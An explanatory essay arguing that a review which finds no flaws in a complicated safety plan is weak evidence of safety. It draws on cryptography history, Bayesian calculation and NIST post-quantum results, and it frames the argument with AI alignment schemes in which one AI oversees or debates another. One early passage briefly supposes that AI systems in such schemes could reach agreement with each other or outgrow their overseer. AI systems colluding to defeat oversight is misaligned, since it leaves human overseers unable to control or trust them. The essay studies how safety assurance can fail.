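# Why failing to find flaws in a complicated safety proposal is weak evidence that it is safe

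## A reviewer who can find nothing wrong with a plan

People who want to build or run something dangerous usually have to show someone else a plan for keeping it safe. The reviewer looks for flaws, meaning features that would make the plan fail in use, whether or not anyone has noticed them. An empty search, one that finds no flaws, means either that the plan has none or that the reviewer missed one. The question of how much an empty search should reassure the reviewer matters most where nobody can simply try the plan to see whether it works. Writers on secret codes worried about a version of this question in the nineteenth century. More recently it has come up in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their builders intend, where many proposals are elaborate and a failed trial could do great harm.

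In June 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a thought experiment about this in an essay called "Godzilla Strategies". Mega-Godzilla is threatening Japan, and some clever researchers propose sending Godzilla to fight it. They give the mayor of Tokyo, who has to approve or reject the plan, a long explanation of the safeguards meant to protect the city. The mayor reads it all and can't think of a problem they haven't addressed. Wentworth says the mayor obviously should not conclude that Tokyo will survive, and can be right about this without being able to say where the plan goes wrong.

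The monsters stand for AI systems. Wentworth had in mind plans in which one AI oversees another, plans in which two AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, and plans in which a more or less trustworthy AI helps to design its successor. Alignment researchers already discuss how such arrangements could fail. One of the two systems might become much more powerful than the other, or the two might reach an agreement with each other, or their rivalry might settle into a stable pattern that is bad for people. Wentworth thinks these lists are useful for guiding technical work. His worry is about what they do to someone who is judging the plan as a whole, because that person easily slides from "here are the known problems" to "if we could handle these, the plan would work". The list holds only the failures that somebody has thought of. An unknown unknown, a way of failing that the reviewer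 has not thought of and so cannot give a probability of its own, never appears on it. (Wentworth also holds that such plans are brittle, so that one unforeseen fault is enough to ruin them.)

The story has a weakness as an argument. Most people would refuse to summon Godzilla before reading about the safeguards, so their refusal may have very little to do with the logic of reviewing plans. Cryptography is a better example of that logic because people don't fear ciphers, and many ciphers that their inventors thought unbreakable were later broken.

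### Schneier's law and its forerunners

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) published a memo to amateur cipher designers in his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. He was seeing about two new amateur designs a week and thought it unlikely that any of them were secure. He wrote that anyone, from a beginner to the best in the field, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". It is difficult to create one that nobody else can break after years of analysis, and the only way he knew to establish that was to have the best cryptographers spend years analysing it.

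He told a story about a friend, also a cryptographer, whom an amateur kept pestering with a cipher. Each time the friend broke it, the amateur patched it and brought it back. Eventually the friend put three envelopes on the table, said each contained a different attack on the latest version, and told the amateur to read one and return only after discovering the other two. The amateur never came back. Presumably he had checked the cipher himself after every repair, and he may well have looked hard, but he had missed at least three flaws that an experienced cryptographer could see.

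Doctorow (2004) later named the idea "Schneier's Law" in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, a talk on copy protection, and worded it to cover every kind of security system. He concluded from it that the only experimental way for designers to discover their mistakes is to describe the system to all the smart people they can reach and ask them to break it.

The observation is much older. Edgar Allan Poe remarked in 1841 that few people can be made to believe it is hard to invent a secret writing that will baffle investigators (quoted in Ekert, *Cracking codes*, 2005). David Kahn wrote in *The Codebreakers* (1967) that few false ideas have gripped intelligent men more firmly than the belief that they could invent an unbreakable cipher just by trying. The fullest account is in the mathematician Charles Babbage's 1864 autobiography. He writes that everyone even moderately acquainted with deciphering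 is convinced he can construct a cipher nobody else could read, and that the cleverer the person, the deeper the conviction (extracted in MacTutor, *Charles Babbage and deciphering codes*).

Babbage had held the belief himself for many years. He once compared notes with Davies Gilbert, the President of the Royal Society, who also claimed to have an inscrutable cipher, and they found that they had invented the same one. This understandably made them both more confident, since two able people had now considered the cipher and neither could see how to break it. But both had invented it, by similar routes, so whatever one had overlooked the other was likely to have overlooked too. Babbage broke the cipher himself years later.

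In *Schneier's Law*, a later post about the history of the phrase, Schneier writes that Poe and Babbage had remarked on the belief that one can make an unbreakable cipher, and that his own point is about an inference: people make a cipher that they can't break "and then use that as evidence" that nobody can. The mayor of Tokyo risks making the same inference about the scheme.

The mayor did not design the scheme, so he or she has no pride invested in it and may not share its designers' blind spots. But the mayor also presumably knows far less about monsters than the researchers do, which makes the review weaker. When someone hands Schneier a system and calls it secure, he wants to know what that person has broken before, and the same question applies to a reviewer. If the mayor has never found the fatal flaw in anybody's monster scheme, the city has little reason to think he or she would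 have found one in this scheme.

### What the thesis is, and what it is not

If a reviewer looks for flaws in a plan and finds none, that is some evidence that the plan is safe, but usually weak evidence. For a given amount of reviewing, the more complicated the plan, the weaker the evidence.

Suppose someone thinks a lost key is equally likely to be in this room or somewhere else. That 50% is the prior, the probability they give a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account. The posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The room is small and tidy, so a search would find the key 95 times in 100 if it were there. Out of 200 such cases, the key is in the room in 100, and the search misses it in five of those. In the other 100, the key is elsewhere and the search finds nothing. The key is therefore in the room in only five of the 105 searches that find nothing, so the posterior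 is about 5%. Now suppose the room is a cluttered warehouse, where an afternoon's search would find the key only ten times in 100 if it were there. This time 190 of the 200 searches find nothing, and the key is in the warehouse in 90 of them. The posterior is about 47%, barely below the prior.

In both cases the report is "I looked and found nothing", and the effort may be the same too. The cases differ only in how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find.

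Complicated plans are like the warehouse, but harder to search in one respect, because a flaw can lie in how the parts interact. Two safeguards that each work alone can stop each other from working when combined. A plan with ten parts has 45 pairs that might interact badly, and a plan with 100 parts has 4,950, not counting larger groups. In one week, a reviewer can cover a much smaller share of the second plan than of the first. Length is only a rough guide to how hard a plan is to review. A long plan whose steps can be checked one by one may be easier to review than a short one in which everything depends on everything else. Complexity probably also makes a plan more likely to have flaws in the first place, but that is a separate effect. It lowers the prior probability that the plan is safe, whereas the thesis concerns how far the review should move the reviewer from that prior.

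Three other claims sound like the thesis, and people sometimes slide into them.

The statisticians' slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. A reviewer can't find a flaw in a sound plan but will find one in a flawed plan at least some of the time, so finding none should raise the reviewer's confidence a little. Only a search with no chance of finding anything should leave that confidence unchanged. The philosopher Elliott Sober reads the slogan charitably, as meaning that absence of evidence is typically not very much evidence of absence. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a comment on Sober, prefers to read it as a point about objective evidence, but Sober's reading matches the thesis here. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* uses the example of the fossil record. Fossils form only rarely, so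 a gap in the record is evidence that no creature lived in that period, but very weak evidence.

It would also be a mistake to think a plan is less safe just because a reviewer found no flaws, unless flawed plans are more likely than sound ones to come through a review clean. Yudkowsky's essay, reprinted on Read the Sequences, gives a notorious example of this error. In February 1942 the California politician Earl Warren testified at a congressional hearing about Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that there had been no sabotage so far, Warren replied that this was the most ominous sign of all, because it convinced him that the sabotage was being saved for a coordinated attack. But if sabotage would have been evidence of a plot, its absence must be at least slight evidence against one.

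After a weak review, the mayor should believe roughly what he or she believed before it, and with Godzilla, disaster was already close to certain. Wentworth's "obviously not" rests on that prior belief and on Wentworth's views about brittleness. Someone who starts out thinking that an AI oversight scheme has decent odds can accept that finding no flaws is weak evidence of safety, and still think the same after a weak review that finds none. Schneier himself allows that amateurs occasionally design strong ciphers.

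Finally, the thesis does not imply that nothing can be shown to be safe, though Herley (2016) makes a respectable argument for a similar claim in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. He argues that breaking a computer system establishes that it is insecure, but no observation can establish that it is secure. He is right if "shown" means shown with certainty, and even mathematical proof does not completely solve the problem. The *Status Report on the First Round* of the competition to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, a US government cipher, describes a candidate called DFC that came with a "provable" guarantee against some forms of attack. The guarantee held within a particular mathematical model, and other researchers then attacked reduced versions of DFC from outside that model. DFC's own submitters conceded that provable security was no panacea beyond its domain.

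But people who approve plans rarely need certainty, and some searches that find no flaws can still be strong evidence of safety. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* advises publishing a new cryptosystem in full and using it only after a long and thorough public review has found no weaknesses. That advice would be pointless if finding no weaknesses were never evidence of safety. Some readers of "Godzilla Strategies" complained that its reasoning would condemn every possible plan, just as one can say of any aeroplane that it might fall out of the sky. The complaint would be fair against a rule of never trusting a review that finds nothing. It doesn't apply to the thesis here, which is that the weight of such a review depends on how likely it was to find a flaw.

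### What the mayor needs to know

So even an honest report from the mayor that no problem came to mind doesn't settle the matter. Its value as evidence depends on the answers to three further questions.

How strongly a search that finds nothing supports the plan depends on the chance that this mayor, with this much time and this much knowledge of monsters, would have found a fatal flaw if there were one. This detection probability determines the likelihood ratio, the factor by which an empty search multiplies the odds that the plan is sound. The mayor should not infer the detection probability from how long people have been looking. The Vigenère cipher had resisted the best attempts to crack it for 300 years when, according to Plan 28's *babbage as code breaker* (2013), a Bristol dentist named John Thwaites reinvented it in 1854 and challenged Babbage to break it. Babbage did, but his success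 stayed out of public view. Friedrich Kasiski found a solution independently and published it nine years later. Until then, anyone who consulted the public record would have thought the cipher was still unbroken.

How thorough a search needs to be depends on how much harm would follow if it missed something. A 5% chance that the key is still in the room is nothing to worry about, but a 5% chance of losing Tokyo is intolerable. The users of a broken cipher lose secrets, perhaps for years, but they can change to another cipher if they find out. The mayor may not get a second attempt, so a review that was good enough for the cipher could be far from good enough for a plan to deal with the monsters.

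A doubt can be right even when the person who has it can't explain it and all the detailed arguments are on the other side. Many years after his conversation with Davies Gilbert, Babbage was explaining their cipher to a friend, Dr Fitton, who agreed that it was secure. While he was still talking, Babbage had what he calls "an indistinct glimpse of defeating it". Fitton rejected the idea entirely, so Babbage asked him to write a few sentences in the cipher and offered to spend a few hours on them. Babbage couldn't read the first message until he proved that it didn't follow the agreed rule, which Fitton's sister, who had helped to compose it, had misunderstood. By the evening of the next day he had read both that message and a corrected one. His vague doubt was right, and the confident agreement of three intelligent men, himself included, was wrong. But Warren was also confident in 1942, and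 one correct hunch doesn't show how often hunches are right. Babbage could also test his doubt quickly, by asking for a sample and working on it for an evening, whereas the mayor has no small trial of that kind available.

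## How much evidence an empty search provides

An empty search was stronger evidence in the tidy room than in the warehouse because only the search of the room was likely to succeed. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when evidence arrives, lets us calculate how strong such evidence is. The calculation is simplest with odds. Someone who thinks a plan is 20% likely to be sound gives odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, that it is. To revise those odds, they multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the plan is sound divided by its probability if the plan is flawed.

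For an empty review, both probabilities are easy to write down. A review of a flawed plan comes back empty when the reviewer misses the flaw, which has probability 1 − d. A review of a sound plan comes back empty unless the reviewer raises a false alarm, meaning an objection to something that would in fact have worked. If f is the chance of a false alarm, then

likelihood ratio of an empty review = (1 − f) / (1 − d)

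Suppose for now that reviewers never raise false alarms, so f is zero. A review with a 50% chance of finding a flaw then has a ratio of 2. At 90% the ratio is 10, and at 99% it is 100.

Suppose a mayor starts out thinking the Godzilla plan is 20% likely to be sound, which is odds of 1 to 4. If d, the chance that a review finds a flaw in a flawed plan, is 50%, an empty review doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. If d is 90%, the odds rise to 10 to 4, or 71%. To be 99% sure, the mayor needs odds of 99 to 1, which is 396 times the starting odds. The review would have to miss no more than one flawed plan in 396, so d would have to be at least about 99.75%.

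False alarms also affect how much evidence a clean report provides. A reviewer who objects to 90% of flawed plans and 90% of sound ones has a ratio of 1, so a clean report from that reviewer is no evidence that a plan is sound. But a reviewer who raises many false alarms can still be useful. One who objects to half of all sound plans and 99% of flawed ones has a ratio of 50.

Engineers often report a test's chance of catching an unsafe system in a form that people mistake for the probability that the system is safe. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains what "95% confidence" means when a self-driving car has covered many miles without a failure. If the car's failure rate were above the stated limit, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures over that distance. Someone who initially thought the car was 20% likely to be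 safe, and who assumes that a safe car never fails, would be only 83% sure it was safe after it passed a test that misses unsafe cars 5% of the time.

### Arguments from ignorance

Philosophers call reasoning from what nobody has found "the argument from ignorance", and logic textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy. A standard example is "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". Scientists regularly rely on arguments that look rather similar, such as "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects". Oaksford and Hahn (2004) conclude in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples are "not unsound but simply weak".

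Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, calculate the strength of such an argument from a test's sensitivity and selectivity. In the drug example, sensitivity (d) is the chance that a toxic drug will show toxic effects in the test, and selectivity (1 − f) is the chance that a harmless drug will show none. In their view, the argument about ghosts is weak because people doubt that any test would detect a ghost and few people believed in ghosts to begin with. Other arguments of the same form can be convincing.

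People seem to grasp some of this without the mathematics. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to read short dialogues and rate, from 0 to 10, how convinced one of the speakers should be. Arguments for a negative conclusion scored slightly lower than those for a positive one, 4.27 against 4.53. The reliability of the source made a much bigger difference. Arguments from a good source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, while those from a poor one, such as passers-by in a television street interview, averaged 3.21. The study measured what people find convincing, which may differ from what ought to convince them.

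Their other experiment bears more directly on lists of known problems. If a railway timetable doesn't mention Hatfield, a passenger can safely conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. But a secret treaty between two countries may well exist even if a newspaper archive doesn't mention it. The two records differ in epistemic closure, the degree to which a record contains everything of its kind. When Hahn and colleagues gave 72 undergraduates arguments based on a timetable, a newspaper archive, a library catalogue and a set of hospital notes, the ratings varied considerably with the kind of record. The mayor's list of known problems is much more like the newspaper archive than the timetable, so a problem's absence from the list is weaker evidence that the problem doesn't exist.

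Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that failing to find a good argument for a claim is, under certain conditions, evidence against it. The main conditions are that the thinker doesn't know how many good arguments exist, and that the more there are, the more likely the claim is to be true and the more likely the thinker is to have found one. A reviewer assessing the claim "this plan is flawed" usually meets these conditions. But Eva and Hartmann also warn against "selective epistemic vision", which is noticing the lack of arguments on one side while ignoring the lack on the other. A reviewer who can't say why a complicated plan would fail may be equally unable to say, without relying on the designers' explanation, why it would work. The first inability is evidence that the plan works and the second is evidence that it doesn't, so a report that mentions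 only one misleads the person who has to decide.

Finding nothing is also harder to interpret than finding something. Strevens explains why using the fossil example from Sober's 2009 article on absence of evidence. If an expedition digs up a fossil of an intermediate species, everyone should agree that the species existed, however likely they had thought the find was. If the expedition finds nothing, the conclusion depends on how likely it was to miss a species that did exist. That depends on where the animals lived, how often they fossilised and whether the team dug in the right place, all of which people can reasonably disagree about. Strevens agrees with Sober that an empty dig counts slightly against the species, but thinks that agreeing on this is worthless without some agreement on how much it counts, because one can't otherwise tell whether the species probably never existed or the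 search was far too limited.

### Why more reviewers help less than they seem to

One way to strengthen a weak review is to add reviewers. Suppose ten of them work independently, and the mayor knows that each has a 50% chance of finding a flaw if there is one. A flawed plan gets past all ten with probability 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. If none of them finds a flaw, the likelihood ratio is 1,024, and the mayor's confidence in the plan should rise from 20% to 99.6%.

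But the mayor probably doesn't know d. Suppose that d is the same for all ten reviewers and, for all the mayor knows, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The chance that all ten miss the flaw is then 1 in 11. Imagine that each reviewer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and finds the flaw if that number is below d. All ten miss only if d is smaller than all their numbers. Since d is also a random number between 0 and 1, it is one of eleven numbers that are equally likely to be the smallest. With n reviewers, the chance that all miss is the integral of (1 − d)ⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1), so the ratio is n + 1. Ten empty reviews therefore give a ratio of 11 and raise the mayor's confidence from 20% to 73%.

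In this version, each empty review is weaker evidence than the one before, because it also gives the mayor reason to suspect that these reviewers aren't good at finding this kind of flaw. The first empty review doubles the odds, the second multiplies them by 3/2, and the tenth multiplies them by only 11/10. The mayor would need 395 empty reviews to become 99% sure. Nine would be enough if the mayor knew that d was 50% and that the reviewers missed flaws independently.

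Some flaws may be invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because nobody in the field has yet had the idea that would reveal them. If a share q of flawed plans have only flaws of this kind, at least that share will pass any number of reviews, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/q. With q at 10%, ten thousand reviewers could not raise the mayor's confidence above 71%, the level that a single reviewer with a d of 90% would have produced. Babbage and Gilbert were in this position with the cipher they had both invented.

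The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how much a shared blind spot can delay a discovery. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Each of its two flight recorders had a beacon meant to emit sound under water. Two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. A sonar team then searched an area the ships hadn't covered, and in 2010 other teams searched a rectangle that experts on ocean currents had recommended. Neither search found the wreck. The French accident investigators then asked Stone, Keller and colleagues for a map of where it might be. As they describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), they generated 75,000 possible positions and multiplied the probability of each by the chance that the searches so far would have missed a wreck there. They then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. This is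 the same calculation as the mayor's, with 75,000 hypotheses instead of two.

The beacons might not have been working. If both were dead, the ships could not have heard them anywhere, however long they listened. The analysts gave the investigators one map that assumed working beacons and another that assumed dead ones. In April 2011, after one week of searching near the middle of the circle that the aircraft could have reached, a team found the wreck in a spot that the listening ships had already covered. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, thinks that the ships would very probably have detected working beacons. He adds that it would have been better to calculate the probabilities of beacon failure and of each location together, so that a month of silence counted as evidence about both. A mayor with ten reviews that found no flaws should likewise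 become more confident in the plan and less confident in the reviewers.

Sometimes unanimity should even make people less confident. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) consider witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. Based on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect about 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assume a 1% chance that the police ran the line-up so badly that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the chance of guilt starts at 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 has this bias, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Real witnesses disagree so often that a long run of agreement points to a problem with the line-up. The paper cites a rule of ancient Jewish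 law that seems to reflect the same reasoning. Under that rule, a defendant in a capital case went free if all the judges voted to convict.

This reversal can happen only if reviewers sometimes raise false alarms, as real reviewers do. If they never did, a sound plan would always get a clean report, and extra clean reports could at worst add nothing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that nobody has properly read the plan because each reviewer is relying on the others, and that otherwise each reviewer has a d of 90% and a 30% chance of objecting to something harmless. One clean report then has a ratio of 4.9 and two have a ratio of 8.7, but ten have a ratio of only 1.5, because ten people who had read the plan would almost certainly have objected to something.

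The same problem arises in software testing. A program that runs thousands of times without failing looks very reliable if each run is an independent test. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic", because a program with an unacceptably high chance of failure can still be very likely to pass a long series of tests if the tests resemble one another. The paper's example is the protection system of a nuclear power plant. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor who wants to rely on failure-free runs needs other evidence to rule out the pessimistic explanations for them.

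### What happens as a plan gets more complicated

Suppose a plan has 20 parts, all of which must work, and each independently has a 5% chance of containing a flaw. The chance that all 20 are sound is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. If a reviewer who catches half of all flaws finds none, the probability that any one part is sound rises from 95% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5), or 97.4%, and the probability that all 20 are sound rises to 59%. For a plan with only three such parts, the same kind of review raises the probability that all are sound from 86% to 93%. The reviewer of the longer plan therefore has much less reason to trust it, despite having checked nearly seven times as many parts.

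Nearly all of that difference comes from the prior. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1 for the short plan and 2.6 for the long one, so finding nothing is slightly stronger evidence for the long plan. This is because a flawed plan with 20 parts may have several flaws, and the reviewer needs to find only one. If reviewers still caught half of all flaws in longer plans, complexity would make flaws more likely without making the review weaker evidence.

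A reviewer needs more time to search 20 parts as thoroughly as three. If the reviewer spends the same total time on the 20-part plan as on the three-part one, each part gets 3/20 as much time. Assuming each hour spent on a part catches the same fraction of its remaining flaws, the chance of catching any given flaw drops from 50% to about 10%. Finding no flaws then raises the probability that the plan is sound from 36% to 40%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

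Interactions between parts make this worse. Three parts form three pairs, and 20 parts form 190. If each pair has a 0.5% chance of clashing even when both parts are sound, the 20-part plan has a 14% chance of being free of both kinds of flaw before review. Suppose a reviewer checks the parts one at a time, with a 50% chance of catching a flaw inside a part and no chance of catching a clash. If that reviewer finds nothing, the chance rises only to 23%. For the three-part plan, clashes barely matter, and the same empty review raises the chance from 84% to 91%. To notice a clash, someone has to understand both parts well enough to imagine them operating together, perhaps only in unusual conditions. When a team divides a long plan among specialists, quite possibly nobody is looking for clashes. So d tends to fall as the parts of a plan become more interdependent, and this accounts for most of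 the reason an empty review of a complicated plan is weak evidence.

These figures assume that flaws in different parts are independent. Without that assumption, the chance that all 20 parts are sound could be anything from zero to 95%. It would be 95% if flaws always occurred together, for example because a single misunderstanding by the designers would cause a flaw in every part, and zero if exactly one part were always flawed. Flaws that occur together are also easier to find, as long as the reviewer has an independent chance to notice the mistake in each part. But a reviewer who shares the designers' misunderstanding is as likely to miss it in all 20 parts as in one.

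### Whether the numbers mean anything

The numbers used here are invented. Nobody knows the prior probability that a scheme for controlling monsters is sound, or has measured the mayor's d. Hahn and Oaksford argue that such numbers can be as coarse as the problem allows, in reply to writers on argumentation who say that putting numbers on beliefs demands an exactness people don't have. Someone might use only five values, from "very unlikely" to "almost certain", and vary them to see whether the answer changes. Hahn and Oaksford also point out that two people with different priors can agree on how strong a piece of evidence is, because the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the prior.

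The table shows the probability that a plan is sound after one review finds no flaws, for a wide range of prior probabilities that the plan is sound and chances that a review would catch a flaw. The calculation assumes that a review never reports a flaw in a sound plan.

| Probability before the review | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 90% | d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 22% | 33% | 71% | 96% |
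| 50% | 53% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 80% | 82% | 89% | 98% | 99.8% |

Some conclusions hold without exact inputs. A review with a d of 50% or less can at most double the odds that the plan is safe, so it can't raise anyone's confidence from below 50% to above 67%. Someone who starts out 80% sure needs a d of about 96% to become 99% sure, and someone who starts lower needs a higher d. The ceiling of 1/q applies regardless of the prior or the number of reviewers.

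Mistakes about d also matter more when d is high. Someone who puts d at 10% when it is really 30% gets a ratio of 1.1 instead of 1.4, which is a small error. Someone who puts it at 99.9% when it is really 99% gets a ratio ten times too high, and probably nobody can tell those two values apart by feel. Uncertainty about d also lowers the ratio. If the mayor is 90% sure that d is 99% but allows a 10% chance that it is only 50%, the ratio is 17 instead of 100. So it is fairly safe to judge from rough numbers that a review is weak evidence, but risky to judge that it is strong evidence unless somebody has measured how often such reviews succeed.

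Whether the plan is more likely to be sound than not, however, depends on d. For someone who starts at 20%, the answer is no if d is 50% and yes if d is 90%, so a mayor who can't choose between those values can't settle the question by arithmetic. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* warns of a similar problem with cars. When testers have seen few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on their initial assumptions, and filling in a complete prior just to make the calculation possible risks "dangerously unsound reasoning". The paper discusses a remedy called conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only beliefs they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and then work out the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs. Even so, in one of the calculations in *Conservative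 Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the lowest probability of fault-free software that the stated beliefs permit rises towards 100% as failure-free runs accumulate.

Stone and colleagues, who analysed the Air France search, also worked with rough numbers. After talking to the investigators, they weighted their three accounts of where the aircraft came down at 35%, 35% and 30%, and they note that searchers often have to estimate the power of their sensors by judgement. Their map still led to the wreck within a week. This is only one success, and the searchers had the advantage of knowing that the wreck was somewhere inside a particular circle. But it partly answers Strevens's worry, since rough agreement on how much evidence an empty search provided was enough to decide where to look next.

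### The fourth bridge

The discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer is seeing a finished plan for the first time, but designers usually show a plan to someone, fix what that person finds and bring it back. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, compares this to an engineer whose first bridge collapses after a day. His second lasts three days, and his third lasts two weeks and falls in the first rainstorm. The fourth has stood for a month and survived two rainstorms, and Schneier asks whether anyone should believe that it is safe.

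The fourth bridge has stood for a month, longer than the other three combined, but this is almost no evidence that it is good. Each successive bridge lasted three to five times as long as the one before. If that pattern continued, a bad fourth bridge would stand for roughly six to nine weeks, so we would expect it to still be up after a month, just as a good bridge would be. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

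Schneier had a client who behaved like the engineer. The client had no training in cryptography but badly wanted his own cipher, and he hired Schneier's firm to analyse it. The firm broke the cipher in a day, the repaired version in two days, and then the next version as well. The fourth held out for the 40 hours the contract allowed, and the client went away happy. Schneier thought the client was in a way worse off than before, because his obviously bad cipher had been replaced by one whose flaws were harder to see, and he had a written analysis to show buyers. A competent cryptographer looking at it for a few days would probably find nothing either.

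Each round of review and repair removed the flaws that this firm could find in the time allowed and left the ones it couldn't. By the fourth version, any remaining flaws were mostly ones of a kind the same people had already missed several times, so d for those flaws was far lower than the firm's general record would suggest. Given enough rounds, almost any design will pass, even an unsound one.

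A design's earlier failures in review are also evidence about its designer. Suppose half of designers are careful and half are careless. Careful designers leave a flaw that the reviewer can see in 10% of their designs and, independently, a flaw that the reviewer can't see in 10%. For careless designers, the figures are 90% and 80%. If a design passes its first review, its designer is probably careful, and the chance of a hidden flaw is 17%. If the reviewer finds a flaw and the designer fixes only what the reviewer found, the repaired design gets the same clean report, but the chance of a hidden flaw is 73%.

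*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that in safety-critical software, nobody expects the checks made after construction to reveal any faults, because the quality should already be so high by then. A final check can still be valuable if it looks for faults differently from the developers' earlier checks, but if it only repeats them, it is likely to miss what they missed.

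Schneier says that most good cryptographic systems became good through repeated breaking and fixing, and gives the example of IPSec, a standard for protecting internet traffic. A committee designed it in public, and many people who knew that it would be important proposed changes, broke them and argued over the results. These critics had different skills, so one could catch a flaw that another had missed. The client's cipher got only 40 more hours of review, from a firm whose methods had already shaped it. A mayor who receives the fourth version of the Godzilla plan should ask what was wrong with the first three, and whether anyone who hadn't read those has read this one.

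## How often expert review misses flaws

Reviewers rarely know their own d, the chance that they would find a flaw if there were one. To estimate it, researchers need a set of flawed plans and a record of what reviewers noticed in them. They can follow a large group of reviewed plans for years to see which ones fail, or they can plant errors in a document and send it to reviewers without telling them about the errors. The best example of the first method comes from cryptography, and the best-known examples of the second come from a medical journal.

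### Sixty-nine submissions

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for post-quantum schemes, meaning methods of encrypting and signing data that would stay secure against an attacker with a quantum computer. It posted 69 complete submissions in 2017 for anyone to attack. In January 2019, at the end of the first round, it chose which ones to consider further.

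In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) checked which of the original 69 schemes cryptographers had publicly broken by November 2023. He chose such a prominent competition partly because, if he had assembled his own collection of schemes, he could have picked, even unintentionally, the ones that gave a striking result.

NIST required every scheme to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, the version of the Advanced Encryption Standard that uses a 128-bit key. NIST estimated that finding an AES-128 key takes about 2^143 basic logic operations. Bernstein calls a submission broken if published work shows that an attacker could defeat the security its designers promised with fewer operations than that. He looks only at the smallest version each team proposed in 2017, and he ignores later repairs and mistakes in the software. If the published work leaves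 it uncertain whether a scheme is broken, he counts it as unbroken. Kyber's designers, for example, estimated that attacking a later version of their smallest size would take between 2^135 and 2^165 operations. Kyber counts as unbroken because the threshold lies inside that range.

A scheme can fail this test even if nobody could break it in practice. EMBLEM counts as broken because of an attack that would take an estimated 2^136 operations, more than any existing computer could perform. But researchers had demonstrated attacks on 20 of the 33 schemes that failed. Some of these attacks were very fast, including one that forged WalnutDSA signatures in under a second.

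Cryptographers had broken 21 of the 69 submissions to NIST by the end of the first round. By November 2023, they had also broken 12 of the remaining 48 (25%), bringing the total to 33 of 69 (48%). NIST had selected 28 submissions for the second round, none of them broken at the time, and cryptographers later broke 10 of those (36%).

The best-known failure among NIST's choices was SIKE. It had been public for more than four years without being broken when NIST advanced it to the fourth round in 2022. A few weeks later, two teams independently published fast attacks on it. One attack took about ten minutes on a single processor core to break a version that was supposed to be as strong as AES-128.

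Bernstein's results don't fit the optimistic guess that at least 90% of submissions would be secure. Nor do they fit the same guess about submissions that had survived a round of public review, or about those that NIST then selected. The gap is too large to explain by bad luck if schemes fail independently of one another, although Bernstein acknowledges that some failures clearly weren't independent.

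### What surviving the first round was worth

Bernstein's tallies set an upper limit on d, though he doesn't estimate it himself. At least 33 of the submissions were flawed from the start, and the first round of review caught 21 of them, or at most 64%. The odds that a randomly chosen submission was sound were at most 36 to 33 before the review, and at most 36 to 12 for a submission that survived it. Surviving the first round therefore multiplied the odds of soundness by at most 33/12, or 2.75. A mayor who was 20% sure of a plan, and then learned that it had survived a review as good as this one, should end up at most about 41% sure.

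Future breaks will lower both figures. Suppose six of the 36 submissions unbroken as of November 2023 are also flawed. The first round would then have caught 21 of 39 flawed schemes, or 54%, and surviving it would have multiplied the odds by 39/18, or about 2.2. If half of the 36 are flawed, the figures drop to 41% and 1.7. Bernstein repeatedly cautions that the true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones. Twelve of the 28 schemes that NIST selected depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and attacks on lattice schemes improved every year from 2018 to 2023. One large enough advance could break several of these schemes at once.

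The 64% is also an average over easy and hard flaws. Some submissions were broken by attacks that used well-known methods and ran in seconds, while the flaw in SIKE took years to find. Careful designers have usually removed the easy flaws before review, so a year of public review probably catches less than 64% of the flaws left in their plans.

The record suggests that NIST's own judgement added no protection beyond the public review. Of the 48 schemes still unbroken after the first round, 12 were broken later. NIST had kept 10 of those 12, but only 18 of the other 36. Bernstein calculates that a random choice of 28 schemes from the 48 would have had less than one chance in 100 of doing so badly. He suggests that NIST may have put speed ahead of security, and that faster schemes may tend to be weaker. He also offers an explanation less critical of NIST: cryptographers may spend more time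 attacking the schemes it has selected, in which case the rejected schemes look safer only because fewer people have tried to break them.

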